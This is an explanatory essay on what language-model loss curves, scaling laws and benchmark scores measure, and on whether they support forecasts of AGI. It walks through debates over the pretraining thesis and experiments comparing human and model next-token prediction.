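# Does human-level performance on language benchmarks imply human-level cognition? What loss curves and benchmark trends can say about AGI timelines

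## What do a language model's loss and a benchmark score measure?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the start of a sentence, it computes a probability for each possible next piece, and a chatbot writes by repeatedly choosing one of these pieces. Around 2020, researchers found that such models' error at predicting text falls smoothly and fairly regularly as developers use more computing power for training. Over the following years, the models' scores on examinations and other tests also rose, in many cases above human scores. Some forecasters treat one or both trends as evidence about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, and a few have used the trends to estimate when it will arrive. Sceptics reply that skill at predicting text or passing tests is a poor guide to the wider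 abilities people mean by intelligence. The dispute depends partly on what prediction error and test scores measure.

A tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. In English, a token averages four to five characters (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025, *Large language models and the entropy of English*). The language model uses the tokens so far to give every token in its vocabulary, often 100,000 or more, a probability of coming next. During pretraining, the first stage of training, an algorithm works through an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

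After pretraining, developers refine the model on chosen examples or reward it for good answers, a stage called post-training. The loss curves in this debate come from pretraining, so they don't measure gains from post-training or from extra computation at the time of use. This omission matters more than it used to, because gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from those two sources, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts.

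### Loss, entropy and perplexity

Loss measures how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. The penalty is close to zero when the model was nearly certain of the right token and grows as that probability falls, so a confident mistake is penalized heavily. The cross-entropy loss is the average penalty over a body of text.

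Loss is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. The best forecast for a fair coin is 50% heads, which gives a loss of −log₂(0.5) = 1 bit for either result. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time and the forecaster knows this, the loss is about 0.15 bits for heads and 3.32 bits for tails. The average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits per flip. No forecaster can do better in the long run, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the coin itself. This minimum average loss is the entropy of the source.

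Suppose someone forecasts the biased coin as though it were fair. Their loss is then 1 bit per flip. The coin's entropy accounts for 0.47 bits of this, and the other 0.53, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, comes from using the wrong probabilities. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explains that a language model's loss is likewise exactly the sum of two parts, the entropy of the next token given the text before it and the average divergence of the model's probabilities from the true ones. Training can reduce only the divergence. Nobody knows the true probabilities for English, so we can measure the total loss but not how much of it comes from each part.

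Many papers report perplexity instead, which is the same quantity with the logarithm undone. The fair coin has a perplexity of 2 and the biased one a perplexity of about 1.4. *The Languini Kitchen* (2023) explains perplexity as the vocabulary size of an imaginary model that gives every token the same probability and has the same loss as the real model. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it faced 20 equally likely options.

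### Units and comparisons

Researchers usually compute loss with natural logarithms, which gives nats per token; one bit is about 0.69 nats. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) estimates that a loss of 1.69 nats per token would remain at unlimited scale, a figure that recurs throughout the debate. To convert this to bits per character, Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, ran the tokenizer of an older model, GPT-2, over a collection of Wikipedia articles and found 4.5 characters per token. The loss is then 1.69 / (4.5 × 0.69), or about 0.54 bits per character, a little below the range of 0.6 to 1.3 that Claude Shannon estimated from human guesses in 1951. A perplexity means very little without its unit, because the same loss gives a perplexity of about 5.4 per token, 7.3 per word or 1.5 per character.

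The conversion is rough because Hoffmann and colleagues used a different tokenizer and a mix of web pages, books, news, code and encyclopedia articles. Liu warns that much depends on how well a tokenizer fits the text.

A single model's loss depends on the text it is tested on. Hoffmann and colleagues measured the loss of their model, Chinchilla, in bits per byte, which for plain English is nearly the same as bits per character. The loss was 0.337 on computer code, 0.476 on legal texts, 0.675 on a collection of books and 1.111 on mathematics problems. A loss of 0.6 might therefore be excellent on one dataset and mediocre on another.

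Loss per token can't be used to compare models with different tokenizers, since a model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions. The usual remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) recommends the result, bits per byte, as a measure that does not depend on the tokenizer, but Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, showed that some dependence remains. In an untrained model that gives every token the same probability, a larger vocabulary raises the loss per token but reduces the number of tokens. These effects do not cancel, and on English web text bits per byte is lowest at a vocabulary of about 24,000. Even with equal vocabularies of 200,000, two released tokenizers gave untrained models scores that differed by 0.88 bits per byte. The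 gap may not stay that large after training, but small differences in bits per byte between models from different laboratories still deserve little weight.

### The scaling law

The 1.69 comes from fitting a curve. Hoffmann and colleagues, at the laboratory DeepMind, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and looked for a formula that would reproduce their final losses. They settled on

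L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Researchers call a formula of this kind a scaling law. The term A/N^α is the penalty for finite size: even a perfectly trained transformer, the standard design for language models, falls short of an ideal predictor if it has only N parameters. B/D^β is the penalty for finite training, since the model has learned from only D tokens and has taken only a limited number of steps. E is the loss that remains when N and D both grow without limit. The published fit has E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

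Those exponents imply steeply diminishing returns. Doubling the parameters removes about a fifth of the size penalty, and doubling the data removes slightly less than a fifth of the data penalty. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, is roughly 6ND, so doubling both quadruples the compute. Liu calculates that a developer who divides compute optimally between size and data needs about a hundred times as much of it to halve the reducible loss, the part above E.

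E is called the irreducible loss, and Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that it "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". This interpretation of a fitted constant is an assumption. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) had already explained that it requires a transformer to match the true distribution exactly, given unlimited data and then unlimited size. If the architecture cannot capture some regularity in language, or the regularity spans more text than the model can take in at once, E includes the resulting loss as well as the genuine randomness. Henighan and colleagues fitted such constants for images and video but could not get a meaningful estimate for language, even from the largest models of the time.

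Measuring a model's loss is not enough to determine the entropy of the text. The loss gives an upper bound, because divergence is never negative, but Liu points out that there is no general method for establishing a lower bound. For example, the digits of π from some remote position onward look uniformly random, although their true entropy is zero. A predictor that failed to recognise them would have the same loss on each digit as on a random one.

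"The entropy of English" may also not be a single number. Shannon thought that uncertainty about the next character levelled off after about 100 characters of context. Scheibner and colleagues ran four modern models over much longer passages and found that, on web text, this uncertainty was still falling slowly at around 10,000 characters. On poetry, it seemed to level off at a higher value. An estimate of E therefore applies to a particular mixture of text and length of context.

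The estimate also depends on how carefully someone does the fitting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published figure, repeated the fit and obtained E = 1.82, or about 0.58 bits per character by Liu's conversion. They traced the discrepancy to rounding and to an optimisation routine that had stopped too early, and the original team confirmed the early stop. The main practical finding, that size and data should grow in equal proportion, still held, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as reproduced and robust. But the change in E adds uncertainty to any forecast based on a model's remaining distance from the floor. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the original fit with unrounded parameters gives a loss of 1.92 nats per token, close to the corrected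 fit's 1.97. However, the original fit puts Chinchilla 0.23 nats above the floor, and the corrected fit puts it only 0.16 above.

### Benchmarks and human baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Most benchmarks in this debate consist of downstream tasks, such as answering questions or writing code, on which researchers test a model after pretraining. A typical example is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has exam-like multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects and is scored by the percentage of correct answers. A benchmark score is easier to interpret than loss but much narrower, because it counts only the answers the benchmark's designers asked for, while loss counts every token of a text.

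Comparing a model's benchmark score with human performance requires a human baseline, the score that people obtained on the same benchmark. Whether the model appears to outperform humans can depend on which people were tested. Hoffmann and colleagues list MMLU scores of 25% for random guessing, 34.5% for the average human rater, 67.6% for Chinchilla and 89.8% for human experts. So in 2022, Chinchilla scored nearly twice as high as the average rater but far below the experts.

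Procedures for measuring human performance also vary. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019) describes some benchmarks that average the scores of several judges, others that use the judges' majority vote, and some that test researchers who helped build the dataset. A majority vote usually scores higher than the average judge because individual mistakes cancel out, so a model could beat the average score but fall short of the majority-vote score on the same questions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, which calls for a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same instructions and with the same tools as the AI system. Current practice falls far short of this standard. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 451 papers on benchmarks and found a human baseline in only 146.

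### From compute to a date

Human-level performance on a benchmark covers one set of questions, while AGI would cover nearly all intellectual work. Forecasters define AGI differently; Liu, for example, would say that it has arrived once AI scientists write papers that pass peer review. Other forecasts concern transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Because this definition is based on AI's effects, the arrival date depends partly on how quickly firms and governments adopt the systems, so a forecast for transformative AI cannot simply be used as a forecast for AGI.

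To get from the measurements to either date, a forecaster has to make several inferences in a row:

compute → loss → test scores → real work → general cognition and a date

A forecast of AGI from loss curves assumes that more compute will keep lowering loss outside the range in which anyone has fitted the formula, and that lower loss will bring better scores on downstream tasks. It also assumes that those scores will carry over to work outside the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which test results often seem to overstate practical usefulness because tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. Finally, the forecast assumes that success at a range of real work will amount to general cognition, and the forecaster needs some way to tell when that will happen.

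Arguments from loss start at the left of this chain. They have the most regular data behind them but the most steps ahead, although some skip a step. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu's "The Direct Approach" (2023), for instance, skips test scores and goes from loss to the length of text over which a model could pass for a human writer. Arguments from benchmarks start in the middle. These arguments can be based on a trend in scores without any theory of loss, and the scores reflect improvements from post-training. But there is no equivalent of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for how the trend should continue, and the estimate of how much progress remains depends on the human baseline.

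## Why would better text prediction lead to general intelligence?

A language model that predicts ice cream will melt in a freezer gives the word "freeze" too low a probability, which raises its loss. The pretraining thesis extends this reasoning to human writing in general, which depends on logic, causation, psychology and facts about the world. It holds that a model that predicts text well enough must have learned all of these, and with them general intelligence. Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) set out the thesis at length soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2.

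### The last bits

Branwen describes training as a series of stages, with rough losses in bits per character. Before a model has learned anything, its loss is 8. Learning how often each letter occurs cuts this to about 5, and learning words and punctuation cuts it to 3 or 4. Learning associations between words (a passage that mentions Jefferson may soon mention Washington) brings the loss below 3, and at around 2 the model's sentences begin to make sense. Between 1 and 2, a few sentences of its output can pass for human writing. Branwen estimates human loss at about 0.7, though that figure depends heavily on how it is measured.

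Late in training, large improvements in understanding produce tiny improvements in loss. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that assigns equal probability to "he" and "she" has one bit more loss on that word than a model that always predicts it correctly. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, the difference is about 0.014 bits per character. Branwen estimates that longer-range mistakes, such as a story in which a character is alive and then dead ten sentences later, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character to the loss. He concludes that the last bits are the "deepest", because only reasoning could fix most of the remaining errors.

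A model might instead reach a low loss by memorising. Branwen argues that this works early on but eventually takes up too much of the model's capacity. A short table of sums takes up less capacity than a general method of addition, but the internet contains far too many sums to store, so at some point the most efficient way to predict them is to add. He expects the same to happen with more general skills, including learning a new task from a few examples.

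The idea that better text prediction leads to general intelligence predates large language models and comes partly from work on data compression. Any text predictor can be used to compress text, storing each token in about as many bits as the model's loss on that token, measured in bits. A model with a lower loss can therefore compress the same text into a smaller file. Matt Mahoney proposed text compression as a test of artificial intelligence in 1999. In 2006, Marcus Hutter launched a prize for compressing an extract from Wikipedia, arguing that compressing it well requires understanding the content.

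In *Will scaling work?*, Patel (2023) presents a debate between an invented believer and sceptic about whether better text prediction leads to general intelligence. The believer argues that the most efficient way to compress a physics textbook is to understand the physics. The sceptic replies that intelligence includes the ability to compress, but that the result of compression is not itself intelligent. Einstein was intelligent because he could come up with relativity, and knowing the theory afterwards did not make him more intelligent. In a language model, the training algorithm does the compressing, so a low loss might show only that the algorithm found the regularities, not that the finished model could find new ones.

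This is a fair objection to treating loss as a direct measure of intelligence, but loss reflects some learning at the time of use as well as stored knowledge. The model's parameters are fixed when it reads a new document, yet it predicts the later pages better if it can work out from the earlier ones who is speaking, what the notation means or what the rules of a game are.

### Four premises

Even if the thesis is true, it doesn't follow that AGI is near. nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, made this gap explicit. The author, a pseudonymous blogger who ran a language-model bot on the website Tumblr and had read tens of thousands of samples of such models' writing, divided the enthusiasts' argument into four premises:

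1. Loss will keep falling as developers add compute and data, with no new conceptual advances.
2. Loss could fall all the way to the entropy of text, so that only true randomness remains.
3. A model that captured every pattern in its training text would have a large share of all human abilities.
4. Loss falls fast enough, in the places that matter, for a feasible increase in scale to make models noticeably smarter.

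Nostalgebraist accepted the first three and rejected the fourth.

The premise that loss will keep falling had good support. GPT-3 stayed on the curve that OpenAI had fitted to much smaller models, and Hoffmann and colleagues later found a similar pattern. The main threat was a shortage of text. Patel's sceptic estimates that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need about 100,000 times more data than was available, and the believer answers that models could generate their own. Developers have not had to rely on falling loss alone, because much of the improvement now comes from post-training and from extra computation when a model is used.

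It is still unknown whether loss could reach the entropy of text. Branwen used a formula with no floor to project that a model trained with a thousand times GPT-3's compute would have a loss of about 1.24 nats per token. This is well below the floor of 1.69 that Hoffmann and colleagues later estimated, and the corrected estimate of 1.82. The figures are not strictly comparable because the texts differ, but a formula with no floor must fail eventually because it predicts losses below the entropy of text. The later fits include a floor, but it may not equal the true entropy. This uncertainty matters less if the important abilities appear at losses well above the floor, since models could then gain them without reaching it.

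### Is human ability a ceiling?

To support the premise that modelling text requires most human abilities, nostalgebraist argues that a perfect predictor would have to be able to continue a textbook on étale cohomology (an advanced area of geometry), a discussion among leading economists who each argue in a different style, or a translation between any two languages that any linguist knows.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. He is answering the common objection that a model trained on human writing can be at most as capable as the best of the writers. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The person who made the list only had to choose primes and multiply them, but a model that predicts the list from left to right has to factor each product, which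 for large numbers is beyond any known practical method on an ordinary computer.

Ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write. Scientists writing a results section report what happened in their experiment, while a model has to predict it. A writer may spend an hour on a verse, but the model must predict each word in a fixed, fairly small number of computational steps. To predict people's mistakes well, it must predict which mistake a particular person is about to make. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress playing an error-prone character. Reproducing the character's errors correctly doesn't imply that she would make them herself.

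The argument shows that the training objective still rewards improvement after a model reaches human level, but not that a model will improve beyond that level. Yudkowsky says that GPT models won't learn to factor large numbers, even though doing so would lower their loss. Perfect prediction can therefore require abilities that models won't learn at any practical scale. Yudkowsky also wrote that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". A reviewer in the comments objected that being human has no upper limit either, since a more capable person does better at it. The reviewer thought Yudkowsky had established only that ordinary human ability is not enough for perfect prediction, but even this weaker claim rules out human ability as a ceiling.

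### Can a model learn meaning from text alone?

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, reject the premise about human abilities. They argue that a system trained only on the form of language, meaning its marks or sounds, cannot learn what the language means. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are about something outside language. Understanding "Open the window!", for example, requires recognizing what the speaker wants done to an actual window. If the training data contain only expressions, they lack the intents needed to learn that relation.

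Their main illustration is a highly intelligent octopus. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable and learns from statistical patterns to predict one speaker's replies. It then cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. It handles small talk well. When the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus has never connected the word "coconut" with a coconut, but a generic compliment passes as a reply. When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it can't give a useful answer. Bender and Koller hold that more messages wouldn't help, because people constantly form new intentions and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. They also argue that a model trained on Java code, but never shown what any program does with an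 input, couldn't work out a program's output.

The essay *To Dissect an Octopus* traces the dispute to a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018. One reply to the argument is that models did things it seemed to rule out. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and got answers such as seven and ten. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM". GPT-3 could do simple arithmetic after training only on text prediction. OpenAI had announced it a little over a month before their paper appeared at a conference.

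Patel's believer cites an experiment on what models learn internally. Researchers trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or that there was a board. They could then reconstruct the position of the pieces from the model's internal state, so the model had learned to track a board that the lists never described. Othello is an easy case, however, because the moves completely determine the board, whereas people in conversation leave most of their world unstated.

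Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues more generally that the objective that shaped a system doesn't describe how the system works. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but people doing algebra are not thinking about either. The essay describes research at the AI company Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude represents its position in the line on a curve in a six-dimensional space and compares positions by a kind of rotation, which is very different from consulting a list of which tokens tend to follow which. The finding is evidence against calling Claude "just a next-token predictor", but it doesn't establish that Claude understands language in Bender and Koller's sense.

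They narrow the objection further in their replies to critics. They accept that public Java code includes unit tests, which pair programs with expected outputs, and that a learner could get some of the meaning of Java from these. They add that its developers would have to equip it to recognise the tests. But ordinary text-prediction training already favours treating the tests specially, because a model can lower its loss on the expected output by working out what the program does. They also accept that training on images or other outside data could supply some meaning, and today's leading models have had such training.

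The surviving part of Bender and Koller's objection is mostly a claim about the word "meaning". They say that if systems trained only on text learned to translate accurately, their argument would imply that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. On that reading, a model could do nearly all intellectual work and still understand nothing. This may matter for philosophy of mind, but it doesn't rule out AGI defined by the work a system can do. The octopus story also implies that systems without grounding will eventually fail in new, practical situations, which can be tested.

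### How much loss buys how much ability?

Even if the first three premises are true and scaling would eventually turn a language model into AGI, the date depends on how much scaling it takes. Nostalgebraist compares a world where models become noticeably smarter with every tenfold increase in compute and data to one where this takes a hundred successive tenfold increases. In the second world, the thesis is correct but has no practical consequences. This would happen if most of the abilities we associate with AGI lay in "the very last tiny sliver of loss" above the entropy of text.

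For example, suppose that one token in ten million depends on research-level mathematics, and that mastering the subject would save a model 5 bits on each of those tokens. The average loss would fall by 0.0000005 bits per token, far too little to notice on a loss curve. Because the deep abilities behind Branwen's last bits would lower the average loss so little, training would also do little to develop them while more common mistakes remained.

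Rare abilities may come sooner than this suggests, because they share skills with common ones. Patel's believer notes that training on computer code makes models better at reasoning in ordinary language. If research mathematics draws on skills that also help predict millions of arguments, programs and homework answers, a model will have learned many of those skills before it learns to predict the rare tokens themselves. How much the skills overlap is an empirical question, and the average loss doesn't measure it.

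Branwen wrote that the pretraining thesis, though logically impeccable, had never convinced him and felt "too much like a magic trick". Plenty of algorithms solve AI in theory but would need a computer bigger than the universe. Text prediction might have been similarly impractical, either because it needed more text than exists or because models would go on absorbing surface facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 changed his mind. It used much the same method as GPT-2 on a larger scale, and it could follow directions and pick up new tasks from examples in the prompt. Branwen took this as evidence that the abilities emerge at a scale people can afford.

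GPT-3's loss was about a quarter lower than GPT-2's. Branwen calculated that it had halved because he compared GPT-2's loss in bits per token (about 3.3) with GPT-3's in nats (1.73). In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.30. If anything, the correction helps his case, since a smaller fall in loss accompanied the same gain in ability. But the evidence is thin, because a single comparison between two models gives no reason to expect another fall of a quarter to bring the same gain.

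Nostalgebraist also questioned whether GPT-3 was much smarter. OpenAI tested it mainly by putting solved examples in the prompt, which measures both whether the model can do a task and whether it can infer which task is intended. Larger models improve at both. A researcher known as janus found that in French-to-English translation, the extra examples seemed mostly to show that a translation was wanted, since GPT-3 could already translate well. And on most of the tasks in OpenAI's paper, GPT-3 did only about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. Either the prompts failed to bring out much of what GPT-3 could do, or the increase in size had added very little.

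Nostalgebraist had the impression that scale made models more reliable without giving them new kinds of ability. Each larger model wrote sensibly for longer before it produced something absurd, but the absurdities were as bad as ever. In one GPT-3 plot summary of a Harry Potter film, the headmaster Dumbledore dies but is alive in hospital soon afterwards, and the text then turns into a bland review.

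In a comment on the post, janus replied that greater reliability can produce a new ability. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and any mistake means failure. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. At 99% per step, the probability rises to 37%, and at 99.9% to 90%. A small, smooth improvement on each step can thus take the model from almost never succeeding to usually succeeding. Nostalgebraist had not considered this argument, and answered that it applies only while the success rate per step is passing through the critical range. When the post appeared in November 2021, it included a note nostalgebraist had added on early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of difficult tasks. Two of the examples shown improved smoothly with model size, and two improved suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

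This explains how usefulness could rise abruptly while loss falls smoothly, but it makes forecasting harder. To predict when a model will complete a task, we would need its success rate on the steps of that task. We can't get that rate from the loss, because loss averages over all text, and most text has little to do with any particular task.

### What larger models turned out to do

Nostalgebraist drafted the post in July 2021 and expected future language models to be "highly impactful, but banal". The models would automate routine language work but would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not. Their abstract reasoning would sound better but remain weak compared with their other abilities, and it would have little effect.

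Better text prediction has led to large gains in ability. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he found with Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This is probably more Lean code than people had ever written, and independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof checkers. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says he guided the search himself and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Even so, GPT-2 could not reliably add three and five, and it is hard to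 describe the difference between GPT-2 and Claude as the same abilities with less noise.

So the forecast about abstract reasoning failed. Nostalgebraist could still defend the narrower claim that pretraining alone would not have produced such a model. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, which rewards models for successful answers, so the Riemann proof can't refute this claim or serve as evidence that lower loss was enough.

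The objection about the missing rate has held up better. In 2020, Branwen asked whether anyone had predicted quantitatively where these abilities would emerge, and answered, "Not that I know of." He gave the same answer when he asked whether anyone knew what a further 30% fall in loss would bring. Claude's success doesn't supply the rate, because it doesn't show at what loss the necessary abilities appeared or how much of them came from pretraining. A forecaster in 2020 with only the loss curve and the pretraining thesis would have had no more reason to expect such a proof in 2026 than in 2060. To get a date, forecasters have had to add a reference point from outside the curve, and an obvious candidate is the loss that people achieve when they predict text.

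## Have language models already passed people at predicting text?

In 2020, soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo looked at graphs of its loss and asked where on them a person would fall. He worried that predicting internet text as well as a person might require human-level AGI, in which case a few more generations of GPT models could reach AGI just by continuing to lower their loss. GPT-3 was clearly not a human-level AGI, so if it already predicted text better than people, that level of prediction did not require AGI. Kokotajlo thought that result would also make it more likely that even GPT-6 and GPT-7 would have massive blind spots, and said it would lengthen his timelines a bit.

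Some people replied that GPT-3 was already well past human level. Branwen accepted the reasoning but believed GPT-3 was still substantially below that level. Nobody had measured people and GPT-3 on the same text, so both sides relied on older figures for human performance.

### Guesses, bets and ratings

The oldest of these figures come from a game in Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). A player who knows the text so far guesses the next character, either one of 26 letters or a space, until they get it right. Shannon took 100 passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and let the player consult a dictionary and tables of letter frequencies. With 100 characters of context, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100 and the second was right 7 times. According to *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii,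 2019), the only player was Shannon's wife.

The number of guesses each character took contains all the information in the passage, because an identical twin of the player, guessing in the same order, could rebuild the text from those numbers alone. The entropy of these numbers, 1.3 bits per character, is therefore an upper bound on the entropy of the text. It is also roughly the loss the player could have achieved by always giving the first guess a probability of 80%, the second 7% and so on. A player who also knew which guesses were more likely to be right could have achieved a lower loss.

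Shannon's lower bound of 0.6 is less secure, since he proved it only for an ideal player. Liu gives the counterexample of a sequence that alternates between 0 and 1, which has zero entropy. A player who deliberately guesses wrong first needs two guesses every time, which raises the "lower bound" to 2 bits. Even if the bound holds, 0.6 is not a loss that anyone achieved, because Shannon was using people's guesses to estimate the entropy of English.

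Cover and King (1978), in *A convergent gambling estimate of the entropy of English*, had players bet on the next character, which shows how confident they were as well as how they ranked the options. Players divided all their capital among 27 characters, and the stake on the correct one was returned 27-fold. Someone who always puts half the money on the correct character multiplies it by 13.5 each time, which is a loss of one bit per character. Someone who spreads the money evenly ends up with the same amount, which is a loss of about 4.75 bits. Twelve players scored between 1.29 and 1.90 bits per character on 75 characters from the Jefferson biography. A recurrent neural network, an older design than the transformer, later scored 1.31 on the same characters after adapting to the rest of the book. So a model much weaker than GPT-3 roughly matched the best players, although 75 characters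 is a tiny sample.

Ren and colleagues repeated Shannon's game with 683 people recruited online, who predicted 172,954 characters from *Wall Street Journal* sentences. Extrapolating to unlimited context, they estimated 1.22 bits per character. They also tried the betting version, but most players gave up before finishing.

These results are far above the human loss of 0.7 that Branwen used. He told a reader that he had started from estimates of the entropy of English, including Shannon's 0.6 and a later figure of 0.8. He leaned towards the low end because the experiments used narrow genres and gave people little training. The 0.7 is a guess about people at their best, and it rests partly on figures that describe the text rather than the people. Even by this guess, GPT-3 is not clearly behind people. Its loss of 1.73 nats per token is about 0.55 bits per character by Liu's conversion, though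 it was measured on different text.

Another figure, a human perplexity of 12 per word, seemed to support Branwen's view. *Estimation of gap between current language models and human performance* (Shen, Oualil and colleagues, 2017) extrapolated it from ratings of sentences, without asking anyone to predict a word. Shen and colleagues gave 24 small models the first eight words of 400 newspaper sentences, and each model completed them by repeatedly choosing its most probable next word. Crowdworkers rated the completed sentences, mixed with the real ones, on a four-point scale from "clearly unhuman" to "clearly human". Each model's score was the number of its sentences rated "clearly human" divided by the number rated "clearly unhuman". The real sentences scored 7.95, and the best model, with a perplexity of 33.6, scored 3.51. Shen and colleagues fitted a cubic curve to the models' scores and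 extended it until it reached 7.95, at a perplexity of 12.

So 12 is the perplexity at which a model's sentences might have passed for human with these raters. The extrapolation is long, and the data are erratic where it begins. One model with a perplexity of 35.9 scored only 1.54, while another with a higher perplexity of 45.7 scored 2.08. The target also depends on the raters' mistakes. They called one real sentence clearly unhuman for every eight they called clearly human, and more accurate raters would have made the "human" perplexity even lower. Shen and colleagues noted that the result agrees with Shannon, because 0.648 bits per character gives a perplexity of 11.8 for a word of 5.5 characters. But 0.648 is close to Shannon's lower bound, and his upper bound of 1.3 bits per character would give a perplexity of about 142.

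In a 2020 presentation, Steve Omohundro compared the 12 with GPT-3's perplexity of 20.5, which came from a different collection of text. The difference in text probably matters little, since GPT-2 had fairly similar perplexities on the two collections. The larger problem is that nobody had measured how well people predict words, which is what the 20.5 measures for GPT-3.

### People and models on the same web pages

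Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues directly compared language models with people in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022, revised 2024). Most of them worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory.

In their first experiment, 60 people guessed the next token in random segments of web pages, seeing the correct token after each guess. Some were staff or advisers of the laboratory, and the rest came from a Facebook group. Over 18,530 guesses, they averaged 29% correct. GPT-3 scored 56%, and even GPT-Neo-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, beat every participant. A few hours of practice made little difference. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%. Ariel Goldstein and colleagues had found something similar using a podcast transcript, on which 50 people combined scored 28% and GPT-2 scored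 36%.

The models might have memorised some of these pages during training. To check, Shlegeris and colleagues compared the models' accuracy on training passages and held-out passages from another dataset. The scores were almost identical (48.1% and 48.3% for the smallest model), so memorisation probably doesn't explain the gap.

Tokenization is a more serious problem. A player who has the right word in mind can still lose the point if the tokenizer splits it in an unexpected place. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap narrowed considerably. They couldn't tell how much of the change came from removing awkward tokens, because the filter also often removes rare names, which models predict better than people do.

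The second experiment was an attempt to measure perplexity, which takes confidence into account. This requires the probability that a person assigns to the correct token. Asking for it directly would reveal the answer, and nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens. Instead, 54 people read the start of a text and then saw two tokens, the true next one and one that GPT-2 small had generated. They rated how likely a given token was to be the true one, choosing from 11 probabilities between 1% and 99%. An answer of 80% means the person considers that token four times as likely as the other.

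Such ratios are enough to recover a probability. Suppose only three tokens could come next and the correct one is "hay". A person gives "hay" a probability of 0.5, "straw" 0.3 and "grass" 0.2. Relative to "hay", their ratios are 1, 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 2, and dividing 1 by this sum gives 0.5. With a real vocabulary, the full sum would take about 50,000 questions for every position in the text, most of them about absurd continuations.

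Importance sampling estimates the sum from a few questions. GPT-2 small draws the tokens to ask about, so plausible ones come up often. The experimenters then divide each ratio by GPT-2's probability of drawing that token, which stops the common draws from counting too much, and take the average. If GPT-2 gives "hay" 0.25, "straw" 0.5 and "grass" 0.25, four typical draws are "hay", "straw", "straw" and "grass". The adjusted ratios are 4, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.6, and their average is 2, the same as the full sum. In general,

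h(y) ≈ 1 / [(1/n) Σ r(x, y)/g(x)]

where h(y) is the human probability of the correct token y, r(x, y) is how likely people consider token x relative to y, g(x) is GPT-2's probability for x, and n is the number of draws. Averaging −log h(y) over 120 positions gives the human loss. Because the calculation combines answers from different people, it assumes that they all have the same probabilities in mind.

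Players knew that one of the two tokens came from a model. Without an adjustment to the scoring, a player who couldn't tell GPT-2's choices from real text would do best by answering 50% every time, however well each token fitted. Shlegeris and colleagues therefore weighted the points by GPT-2's probabilities, so that players would score best by judging only how likely each token was to follow the text.

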